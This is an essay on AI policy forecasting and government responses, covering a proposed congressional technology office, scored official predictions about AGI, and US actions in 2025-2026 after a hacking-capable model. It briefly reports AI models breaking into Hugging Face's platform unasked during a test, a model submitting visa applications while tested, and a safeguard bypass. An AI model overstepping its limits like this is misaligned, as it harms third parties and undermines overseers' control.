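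Huang knows a great deal about chips, but Nvidia's revenue depends on where Congress lets it sell them. Hammond makes the same point about the company's experts in general. The briefings that AI companies sponsor for Congress have a similar conflict of interest. Much of their content may be true, but a staffer also needs somebody with no stake in the outcome to point out what they omit.

Companies can afford to lobby lawmakers often. In 2025, Meta spent $26 million on lobbying, Google $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic $6 million between them. Not all of this concerned AI, but the total of $48.5 million is slightly more than OTA's last annual budget, adjusted for inflation. Moran cites a count showing that six of the largest technology companies together have one lobbyist for every one and a half members of Congress, or more than 350 lobbyists.

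### Did technology assessment improve decisions?

The Bundestag, the German parliament, still has a technology assessment office. Transformer reports that Germany was among the first countries to publish a parliamentary study of generative AI, about six months after ChatGPT appeared, which suggests that a standing office can respond quickly. It is harder to tell whether German legislators made better decisions as a result, partly because the main AI law in Germany is the EU's AI Act, which the Bundestag did not write.

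The evidence for OTA has the same gap. Its admirers cite its hundreds of reports, its peer review and its low cost, but none of these shows what effect the work had. The best evidence would be a law that OTA changed, and its polygraph study may have influenced one. In 1983 OTA reported very little evidence that lie detectors worked for screening employees, and in 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using them that way. The report probably helped, but unions and civil liberties groups had also campaigned against the tests, so Congress might have acted without it.

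OTA's influence is even harder to trace because it often offered several options. If a committee chose one of them, OTA may have persuaded it, or the committee may have used the report to support what it already wanted. The old reports remain public, and many of them described where a technology was heading, so researchers could compare those predictions with what happened. They could also compare laws on subjects that OTA studied with laws on similar subjects that it did not, and see which ones Congress had to fix sooner.

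Without such a study, the main argument for a new office is its low cost. At $100 million a year, it would cost about $190,000 per member of Congress, roughly the salary of one or two experienced advisers. It would pay for itself if it occasionally stopped a large programme based on a misunderstanding. Kosar thinks the real obstacle is public opinion rather than money, since funding for Congress is a tiny part of federal spending. Voters tend to believe Congress already has too many staff, so few politicians want to ask for more.

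But a copy of the old OTA would not suit AI very well. Graves points out that committees matter less than they did in the 1990s, so an office that answers mainly to their heads would miss many of the people who now shape bills. Speed is a bigger problem, because the models would improve a great deal during a year-long study. A new office would need to publish short updates every few months, say which of its earlier conclusions no longer held, and attach dates and probabilities to its forecasts.

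## What have officials predicted about AI, and were they right?

Officials rarely say in public what AI will be able to do by a given date. The table lists five predictions that come close. It also includes a draft law that contains no forecast but suggests what its drafters did not expect.

| Who and when | What they expected | How it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Obama White House, October 2016 | General AI at least decades away, and very unlikely within 20 years | Open until 2036, but much too confident |
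| European Commission, April 2021 | Nothing stated; the draft AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models | Out of date before it became law |
| Ben Buchanan, March 2025 | Extraordinarily capable AI, something like AGI, probably by January 2029 | Largely right already, though loosely worded |
| Ursula von der Leyen, May 2025 | AI would approach human reasoning in 2026 | Right for mathematics and programming, less clear elsewhere |
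| David Sacks, August 2025 | No runaway leader, a continuing need for human direction, no jobs apocalypse | Right about competition, out of date on how much direction AI needs |
| Sriram Krishnan, August or early September 2025 | Imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong" | Premature |

### "At least decades"

The oldest and most precise of these forecasts is in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government. The council defined general AI as a system at least as advanced as a person "across the full range of cognitive tasks". It agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that such AI would not arrive "for at least decades". In the covering letter, President Obama's science adviser and his chief technology officer called general AI very unlikely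 in the next 20 years, or before October 2036.

The council had two main reasons. First, AI researchers had often been too optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took forty. Second, the council thought that each kind of task needed its own methods, so success at one was little evidence of success at others. It knew that progress had recently surprised the experts. On a well-known image recognition test, the best program's error rate had fallen from 26 per cent to 3.5 per cent in four years, below the human rate of 5 per cent. But the council regarded this as progress in narrow AI, and saw "a broad chasm" between narrow and general AI.

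The argument about methods has failed, because training on a huge range of text taught single models many skills at once, including translating, writing programs and proving theorems. The forecast has not failed yet, since no model meets the council's definition, and even the best fell short in Epoch AI's office trial. But ten years remain, and the national security specialists surveyed in 2026 gave a median date of 2032. "Very unlikely" was too strong even in 2016, because experts' dates then ranged from 2030 to centuries away, as the council admitted in a footnote.

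The council also argued that, whether or not fears of superintelligence were justified, the government should do almost the same things in the near to medium term: deal with existing risks to security, privacy and safety, and fund long-term research. That advice was reasonable in 2016, but it depended on someone noticing when the medium term was over. The council had given a subcommittee the job of watching for important milestones.

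White House economists also expected automation to hurt lower-paid workers most, which now looks doubtful. Today's models are strongest at programming and mathematics, which tend to pay well, and they can't do lower-paid physical work such as cleaning hotel rooms. Lower-paid workers could still be hurt most if robots improve, and models may not replace the people whose tasks they do well.

### What the EU left out

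The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. It banned a few uses, imposed strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as ranking job applicants, and required chatbots to tell people they were talking to a machine. It had no separate rules for a model that could do all of these things.

If one company trained a model to continue any text and another built a recruitment tool on it, the draft would have placed most of the duties on the second company, which might have had no way of finding out how the first had trained the model. This made sense if AI products would continue to have one purpose each, but GPT-3, a model that could write, translate and answer questions, had already been available for ten months. The drafters may not have expected AI to stay single-purpose, and may simply have thought that rules for general models could wait. The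 draft let the Commission add high-risk uses later, but only within the areas it already listed, so this power would not have fixed the problem with general models.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the draft's omission of general-purpose AI obvious. Member states' governments had already begun to discuss the subject by then, and the final Act of 2024 has a chapter on it, with extra duties for the most powerful models. The EU was lucky that it legislates slowly, because if it had passed the draft within a year, it would have had to amend the new law almost immediately.

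### An adviser who expected something like AGI

Ben Buchanan was the Biden White House's special adviser on AI until January 2025. That March, he told the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein that he expected extraordinarily capable AI within a couple of years, quite likely during Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. He had presumably seen more of what AI companies were doing than most people had.

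It was harder to tell how close this would come to AGI. Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, traced how the definition of AGI shifted during the interview. It was first AI that does anything a person can do behind a computer, "but better", then AI that can do almost any cognitive task, then "something like that", and finally systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio pointed out that a calculator might meet the last definition.

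The criticism is fair, but the parts of the prediction can be judged separately. Extraordinarily capable AI has arrived. Twenty-one months after the interview, models do research-level mathematics and complete software tasks that take a person about a working week. AI that can do almost any cognitive task has not arrived, and Buchanan had doubted that it would come so soon. He was right about the direction and speed of progress, but his wording was so loose that the prediction was unlikely to prove wrong.

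### "Already next year"

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, made the most disputed of these predictions in May 2025, in a speech about the EU's budget (von der Leyen 2025, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*). The EU plans its spending seven years at a time and had committed 90 per cent of the current budget at the outset. Von der Leyen argued that the next budget should be more flexible, and gave AI as an example. When the EU negotiated the current budget, she said, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She continued, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." She immediately added that nobody could tell where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget. Her argument depended only on the forecast having changed a lot, so it would have worked nearly as well with 2030 as with 2026.

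The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the documents behind the remark. The Commission replied about three months later. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), it cited its staff's professional knowledge and the scientific literature, and named four experts. Three ran companies that sell AI or the chips for it: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The fourth was Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher and professor in Montreal.

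On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter asking von der Leyen to retract the statement. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) counted signatories from Europe, Britain and North America, and the number passed 200 within a week. The Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) reproduces the opening of the letter, which called her statement "unscientific and inaccurate". The signatories wrote that the three company chiefs had been making "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology", and that by repeating them she damaged Europe's reputation for reliable science and fed a speculative bubble. That passage did not mention Bengio. *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025) reported that the signatories also worried that the Commission might be less able to regulate AI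 companies if it took its view of AI from them.

The Commission defended the remark by softening it. A spokesperson said the Commission was not predicting human-level AI in the following year, only saying that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested", according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. The spokesperson added that planning meant preparing for different scenarios rather than guessing the future. The remark was about AI approaching human reasoning, which is less than reaching it, but "we expect this to happen already next year" is still a prediction, and the spokesperson did not explain why the Commission had expected it.

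The ICCL then noticed that a link in the Commission's disclosure led to an address associated with ChatGPT. On 14 November it complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission had used a chatbot in a public document without saying so, possibly against its own guidelines. The link suggests that someone used ChatGPT in preparing the reply, though it doesn't prove that ChatGPT wrote it. The Commission may therefore have collected some of its evidence after the speech.

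### A poor source and a good forecast

The signatories had reason to distrust the company chiefs' dates. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. Soon after that deadline began to fall due, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz put the actual share at about 40 per cent of all code, and 20 to 25 per cent of the code that went into use (*Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress*, 2025).

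Bengio runs no AI company and is known for warning about the dangers of AI, so the charge that the Commission relied only on marketing is too strong. Even so, the views of four famous people don't amount to an assessment. The Commission's own research service could have published an estimate with a range of dates and the reasons for it. The signatories could then have disputed those reasons, and von der Leyen would have had better evidence to cite than what other people said in interviews.

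Von der Leyen's expectation that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026 has held up well. In mathematics, "approach" now sounds like an understatement, since the best models can solve problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. They are also very good at programming, though METR found that their judgment is still weaker. On any ordinary reading, AI has at least approached human reasoning, so the signatories were wrong to call her statement inaccurate. A strict critic can still say that 2026 did not bring human reasoning, because she never defined the term.

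They could still be right about how she reached it. A seller's forecast may turn out to be correct, but a sensible buyer checks it with someone else. The Commission had no visible way of telling an accurate forecast from a sales pitch, and would presumably have repeated the chiefs' predictions even in a year when they were wrong.

In September 2026, von der Leyen again cited the heads of AI companies, this time to argue for caution. She told the European Parliament that the chiefs of the leading companies had called for a slowdown in work on AI that improves itself, and that if the people developing the technology thought so, "we should" too (Stanciuc, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*, 2026). She promised talks with the companies, and Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) adds that she also promised closer cooperation on safety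 with Britain, Canada and other countries.

Advice to slow down is more credible than a promise of rapid progress, because it could cost the companies money. But the chiefs disagreed, so her rule of believing what the developers believe doesn't settle the question. Amodei had called for a slower pace four days earlier, and Altman and Elon Musk supported him. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said the day before her speech that competition already gave companies a reason to build AI safely. Amodei also wanted an exemption from American competition law so that the companies could coordinate, and a slowdown agreed among the leading companies might protect their lead.

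### The White House against the "doomers"

In Washington, predictions went the other way in the summer of 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, and many people found it disappointing. Two days later David Sacks, an investor who was President Trump's special adviser on AI, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (Axios) reproduces much of the post, and *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) covers the rest.

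Sacks's main argument was that the pessimists had expected one model to start improving itself and leave its rivals far behind, but five American companies had instead kept overtaking one another, and their best models had similar scores. Sixteen months later, no company is out of reach of the others, so Sacks was right about that. But AI does now speed up AI research, as METR found at Anthropic, and this can happen at several companies at once.

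He also declared the race over before the date his opponents had predicted. *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of this kind, placed the jump from automated programming to superintelligence in 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace their scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, the jump would come between late 2027 and mid-2029, before allowing for other changes. Progress was slower than they expected, but that does not yet show that the scenario's ending is wrong.

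Sacks expected open-weight models to have a major role because they offered "80-90% of the capability at 10-20% of the cost". They do, particularly the Chinese ones. The percentages are impossible to check because capability has no common unit. A model that gets 90 per cent of the leader's score on a test may fail at the difficult tasks customers would pay for.

Sacks also predicted that profits would be spread across many specialised applications rather than going to a single superintelligence. There is still no single winner, but two makers of general models, OpenAI and Anthropic, together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Judging Sacks's prediction properly would also require the annualised revenue of the companies that build on their models.

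Sacks's description of how people worked with AI has become outdated faster than his other claims. He wrote that models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives, and that people had to give them context, prompt them heavily, check the output and repeat the process. That was a fair account of most office use in 2025. Models can now work through a long software task from one set of instructions, although someone still has to check the result. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's platform, which nobody had asked them to do. They chose a forbidden means, not their own final goal, but that is still more independence than Sacks described.

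Sacks called predictions of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself". Those losses have not happened, so he is right so far. Lichtenberg pointed to a survey that showed layoffs up 140 per cent in July 2025, with nearly half connected to AI and "technological updates". This is weak evidence against Sacks, since a company may prefer to blame technology for layoffs caused by poor sales. However, his comparison with AGI is less reassuring now, because AGI looks less overhyped than it did.

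Sacks added that the situation could change. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, expressed less doubt, writing on X in August or early September 2025 that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

Krishnan promised to explain later, and the only evidence Mowshowitz could find for the remark was GPT-5. One release could not settle the matter, especially as GPT-5 was roughly in line with the long-run trend and OpenAI had a stronger, unreleased model that had just won gold medals in international mathematics and programming contests. Mowshowitz conceded that Krishnan had a reasonable case if "imminent" meant within six months or a year. Policymakers need to look further ahead than that. Fifteen months later, the best public models had a time horizon well over ten times that of GPT-5, and OpenAI was saying that AGI had probably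 begun. No system has met stricter definitions of AGI, so Krishnan may still be right that it is some way off, but nothing had proved that in the summer of 2025.

### Do officials expect too much?

Salvaggio, a designer and researcher, argued in March 2025 that AGI appeals to politicians because it promises a solution to problems they can't otherwise solve, and that the public suffers when politicians believe the promise. He relied on a survey of 475 AI researchers by their professional association, the AAAI. Of those who answered, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

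That result does not show when researchers expected AGI, because someone who doubts that bigger versions of today's models will get there may still expect a new method next year. Companies also relied on more than size. That same month, the writer Benjamin Todd argued that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. He counted on four sources of progress: training on more data, training by trial and error, giving models longer to work on an answer, and building software around them that lets them act as agents. He reports that all four have continued to work.

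Salvaggio's other arguments don't depend on the date. He argues that because nobody agrees on what AGI is, a company can present almost any new product as a step towards it, and a minister who funds the goal can't tell whether the money is achieving anything. He quotes two definitions, and a model could meet one without meeting the other. Amodei's requires AI to be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, while the one from Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman requires it to turn $100,000 into $1 million.

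Salvaggio also warns against postponing decisions because a future AI is supposed to make them easier, such as by accepting higher energy use now in the hope that AGI will solve climate change. Some of these decisions are political, and an AI can't settle what counts as a fair distribution of resources because people disagree about fairness itself. Labour unions have also had little say in a project meant to transform work. Salvaggio wants governments to start from a specific problem and ask which tool would help. This is good advice even for an official who expects AGI in 2028, but officials who follow it too strictly would repeat the EU's mistake of 2021, when the drafters carefully specified the uses and missed the technology that could serve all of them.

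In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) make a similar case about Europe. Shrishak works for the ICCL and signed the letter to von der Leyen. They point out that in its AI Continent plan the Commission expected the next generation of models to bring "a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence", and that in another strategy the EU tells organisations to consider AI whenever they make a strategic decision. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, went further and claimed that machines now surpassed people in intelligence.

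The predicted leap in capabilities came. Wildberger's claim was too broad in 2025 and still is, for the same reason that nobody has yet met the White House's definition of general AI. Shrishak and Birhane are more persuasive about costs than about forecasts. The EU wants to triple its data-centre capacity in five to seven years, and data centres already used 22 per cent of Ireland's electricity in 2024. But a government could want those data centres just to run today's models, so a lower forecast for AGI would not necessarily have stopped the plan. Their other example, a chatbot for Commission staff costing about €7 million over three years, is a small expense for government software.

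Some sceptics also expect more from AI than their headlines suggest. After GPT-5's release, the scientist Gary Marcus wrote in the New York Times that governments should rethink policies built on "wildly overinflated expectations". But Mowshowitz reports that Marcus estimated AGI was about 8 to 15 years away, or roughly 2033 to 2040, when a civil servant starting work today would still have most of their career ahead.

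In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that people and organisations, more than capability, will set the pace of its effects. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this will lead to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

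If they are right, an official can correctly predict when a capability will arrive and still be years off about its consequences. Before a program that reads scans can shorten a hospital's waiting lists, the hospital must decide who is responsible for the program's mistakes, retrain staff and find surgeons for the extra patients it identifies. Mowshowitz gave a similar explanation for Amodei's missed prediction about code, which he attributed more to the slow spread of AI through companies than to weak models.

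The argument is weaker for threats, because a criminal who uses AI to find a hole in a bank's software doesn't have to wait for the bank to reorganise. A cybersecurity agency therefore needs to know what the next model can do, whereas a finance ministry planning for unemployment mainly needs to know how fast firms are changing. Kapoor and his colleagues recommend reforming institutions and call society's ability to withstand shocks the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Institutional reform and greater resilience would help both the agency and the ministry.

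### How officials compare with other forecasters

In October 2026 Todd compared various groups' predictions with 18 months of actual progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record on world politics, had underestimated AI most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies had generally expected too much, and not by much. Todd suggests as a rule of thumb that when company heads said something would happen in six months, it usually took between six and 18.

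Todd has argued for years that people should take AGI seriously, so one would expect him to find this result. But he also faulted his own forecast of a 32 per cent score on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, since models had passed 90 per cent by September. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of the year, but the companies passed that figure about six months early.

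Todd's groups did not include officials. Judging by the statements above, Buchanan and von der Leyen were closer to the company chiefs, while the Obama White House and Krishnan were closer to the superforecasters. This sample is too small to rank officials as a group, and no official in it gave a number that anyone could score.

It would also be a mistake for officials to simply copy the chiefs' predictions, because anyone who always predicts fast progress will do well over a period of very fast progress. In 1957 Simon sounded much like today's chiefs, and an official who believed him would have waited thirty years longer than expected for a computer to become chess champion.

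Ordinary forecasters did fairly well on precise questions about the near future. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared the median predictions in a survey with the results at the end of that year. Respondents predicted 40 per cent on FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and the best model scored 40.7. They predicted 60 per cent on a test of simple computer tasks, where the result was 72.6. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where they predicted 62 per cent and the best model scored 82. A government that relied on these forecasts would have underestimated how good AI had become at hacking.

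## What has made governments change their minds about AI?

In early 2025 the Trump administration treated most warnings about AI as exaggeration. By the end of 2026 it had arranged to examine new models before their release, forced a company to withdraw two of them, and got six companies to promise to hire outside auditors. Many of the same people held office throughout, and reporters closely followed what they were told and by whom, so the American case shows better than most what changes officials' minds.

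On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which had required developers to report their safety tests. Three days later he signed a replacement that, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, effectively ended the testing requirements. He had promised the repeal during his campaign, so it was not a response to anything officials had learned. The repeal also removed one way for officials to learn more, though companies could still submit models voluntarily.

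In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". He said too many rules could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and suggested companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors. David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, complained of a "doomer industrial complex". In June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the government's AI Safety Institute and said people had long used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

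Vance had a reasonable case if he was judging by the products then on sale. The best model of March 2025 completed hour-long software tasks only half the time, which was not enough to alarm banks. But he was talking about AI's future, and public evidence about that soon appeared. METR published a chart in March showing that models could complete increasingly long tasks. The White House wrote in its July 2025 plan that the most powerful systems might soon create new national security risks, and by December models had scored 20 points higher on a hacking test than forecasters had predicted. An official who followed all this would have expected AI to become a serious hacking threat, though perhaps not so soon. At METR's old doubling rate, the best model would have gone from one-hour tasks in March 2025 to tasks of less than four hours by April 2026, but by then a public model had already been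 measured at around 12 hours.

### Mythos and the banks

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), a memo by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, describes one of Anthropic's tests. Engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos to look for flaws overnight and had a complete, working attack the next morning. The model could also combine several lesser flaws into a serious attack.

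Anthropic had not specifically trained Mythos to do this. The ability came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy, so other companies could expect their models to gain it too. The company said Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, and that less than 1 per cent of them had been repaired. It limited access to about 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software.

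The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, held an urgent meeting with the heads of large American banks. The heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended, according to RTÉ's *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks*. A source told reporters that Anthropic had briefed senior officials before the announcement, so the government had not discovered the danger on its own.

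Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*, an article for the news site Semafor, reports that financial institutions had also warned Bessent earlier in the year that advanced models could endanger critical infrastructure, including the Federal Reserve's payment systems. Institutions moved more than $283 trillion through one of these systems, Fedwire, in the first quarter of 2026, at an average of over $5 million a transfer. Private alternatives could not handle all of that if Fedwire failed. Bank leaders had long raised similar concerns and had spent years working on backup systems with the Treasury and the Fed. Bessent therefore already knew how much damage a successful attack could do when he learned that a model might be able to carry one out.

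Officials abroad had much less information about Mythos. About a week before the International Monetary Fund's April meetings, most policymakers expected to discuss the Middle East, private credit and government debt. Instead, Mythos dominated the meetings, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said it was a reminder of "how fast the AI world moves". But most European regulators had not been able to test the model. One European bank executive said the threat was obviously serious if Anthropic's claims were true, but that it was too early to know.

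In early May Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the American government early access to their models through CAISI, Lutnick's renamed institute, so that officials could learn about a model before its public release. The administration could have sought these agreements a year earlier. Meanwhile the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's products, and the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from 50 companies to about 120.

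### An order cancelled and then signed

By May officials had drafted an executive order under which developers could voluntarily submit their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. The White House invited company heads to watch Trump sign it on 21 May, but cancelled about three hours beforehand, when some of them were already in the air. Sacks, who had left his post in late March, had phoned Trump that morning. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also called. Trump said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, and a source told Axios that he "just hates regulation" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026).

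Twelve days later Trump signed a nearly identical version, according to Lennett (2026) in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) found one notable change, a cut in the review period from 90 days to 30. Officials had apparently learned nothing new about the risk from Mythos between the two dates, so persuasion was the main reason the order was stopped and then revived.

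Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June, the NSA uses a classified test of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered". A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, which the government helps to choose. The Treasury runs a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. Under one clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises compulsory licensing.

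Trump's order invites developers to take part, whereas Biden's, which Trump had repealed 17 months earlier, required them to report. The trade site PPC Land therefore overstates the reversal when it describes the new order as a full circle. The new order also sorts models by hacking ability alone. A model that could help someone make a pathogen, or do most of the work of designing its successor, would be covered only if it were also good at breaking into computers.

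### Two models withdrawn and returned

Ten days after signing the order, the administration took the much harsher step of giving Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw its model, a source familiar with the company told Fortune (2026). The source said the government had not mentioned a national security threat before. Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had warned officials of a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, the public version of the company's newest model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was narrow, and the company said other available models could do the same things. Officials replied that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities.

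Lutnick's letter arrived that Friday, 12 June, and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. The company could not verify its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after two weeks of work that Lutnick said had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). It also asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

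Users had been finding ways around chatbots' safeguards since 2022, so officials should have expected someone to do it to Fable. Judging how much this bypass mattered was harder, and the review process in the June order was not due to be ready until August, so Lutnick had to choose between Amazon's warning and Anthropic's denial. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government did not publish the directive, so outsiders can't easily tell whether he was right. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

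### From the Hugging Face break-in to the auditors

Researchers had warned for years that an AI might pursue a goal by forbidden means, and the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed in July, was a real case. Officials again depended on a company to report it. It is hard to find any immediate response from the administration. The administration introduced its voluntary review of new models in early August, but the June order had already set that deadline. In mid-September Trump was still writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

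On 29 September Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Vance praised it in terms close to those he had used in Paris, saying that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

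Trump then set up a task force under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. A State Department spokesman said its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model being tested had submitted visa applications (Gold (2026), *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). By mid-October the task force was telling companies to report such incidents (Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December it agreed deadlines with the six companies. They are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with standards for internal controls and reviews by their boards to follow in January (Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The agreement remains nonbinding (Political Wire (2026), *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*).

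Auditors could help officials, who have depended on companies for information throughout this period. Officials learned about Mythos from Anthropic, about Fable's safeguards from Amazon, and about the break-in from OpenAI. An auditor can find what a company has overlooked or would rather not mention. But the companies will choose and pay the auditors, and the government will be no better informed unless it sees the auditors' findings.

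### Was it Mythos, or something else?

The simplest explanation is that officials responded to a working demonstration after forecasts had failed to move them. Bessent and Powell met the banks on the day of the announcement, whereas the warning in the July 2025 plan had produced nothing so urgent in nine months. Lutnick's conduct also fits this explanation, since in 2025 he called national security a pretext for regulating AI, and a year later he cited it to restrict a model within hours.

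However, similar capabilities did not always get the same response. Tests by OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute found GPT-5.5 almost as capable as Mythos, yet Kahn reports that Washington scrutinised GPT-5.5's wider release less closely. The Hugging Face break-in was in some ways a more alarming demonstration because nobody had asked the models to do it, but two months later Trump was still dismissing the need for guardrails. Demonstrations seem to have been most persuasive when they threatened people who could reach a cabinet member quickly.

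Those people were the banks, and their interests explain why the Treasury runs the clearinghouse, when other agencies usually coordinate the repair of software flaws. A technology industry source asked Axios what expertise the Treasury had in the area. Banks are not neutral advisers. Mueller notes that they have also warned about the risks of letting nonbanks, some of which compete with them, use the Fed's payment systems. But banks had wanted better protection for years without getting this much attention, so their interests alone can't explain why the government acted in April 2026.

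A change of staff fits the timing almost as well as Mythos does. Sacks, the administration's leading opponent of regulation, left his post about two weeks before Anthropic's announcement, which probably gave Bessent more room. Yet Sacks still stopped the order with a phone call in May, and he had not rejoined the staff when Trump signed it in June. Lutnick and Vance were in the administration throughout.

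Voters were hostile to AI, but mostly because of concerns about jobs, children's mental health, schools and data centres. In the week of the cancelled ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters signed a letter urging compulsory testing, but Trump called off even voluntary testing. The next day the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, published a poll in which 79 per cent of Republican voters favoured government testing before release. Public opinion may have mattered more in September, when Trump signed the accord five weeks before the midterm elections. Audits let candidates say that something was being done, though no published evidence shows that this was why he signed.

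Competition with China can't explain the change by itself, because officials used it to argue for both sides. It mattered more as a reason to keep the rules voluntary than as a reason to have them. Trump cited it when he cancelled the order. A month later, Bessent told the Economic Club of New York that he was trying to balance innovation and safety so that America could keep its lead. On the withdrawal of Fable and Mythos 5, an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in its conversations with the company.

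Mythos therefore remains the best explanation for the timing, and the banks largely determined which department took charge. It is less clear that anyone's expectations changed. Trump spoke about regulation in September much as he had in May. The June order deals with a danger that had already appeared, and does not call for any agency to estimate what models will be able to do in two years.

### Alarm in Congress

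Mythos worried members of Congress too. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office, describes a roundtable that a House subcommittee held on 16 April. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, the panel's senior Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would set up sensible guardrails, and imagined a point ten years later when "the house is on fire". Another member asked how congressional districts could attract AI companies.

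The alarm grew in September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, quit the industry on 8 September and accused both of "gambling with our lives". Four days later, Amodei called for a slower pace. When Congress returned on 14 September, the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, demanded a classified briefing for all senators. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) attributes the alarm mainly to Coxon and Amodei, although OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in about seven weeks earlier. Apparently, many members of Congress needed insiders to persuade them that the break-in was a sign of worse to come.

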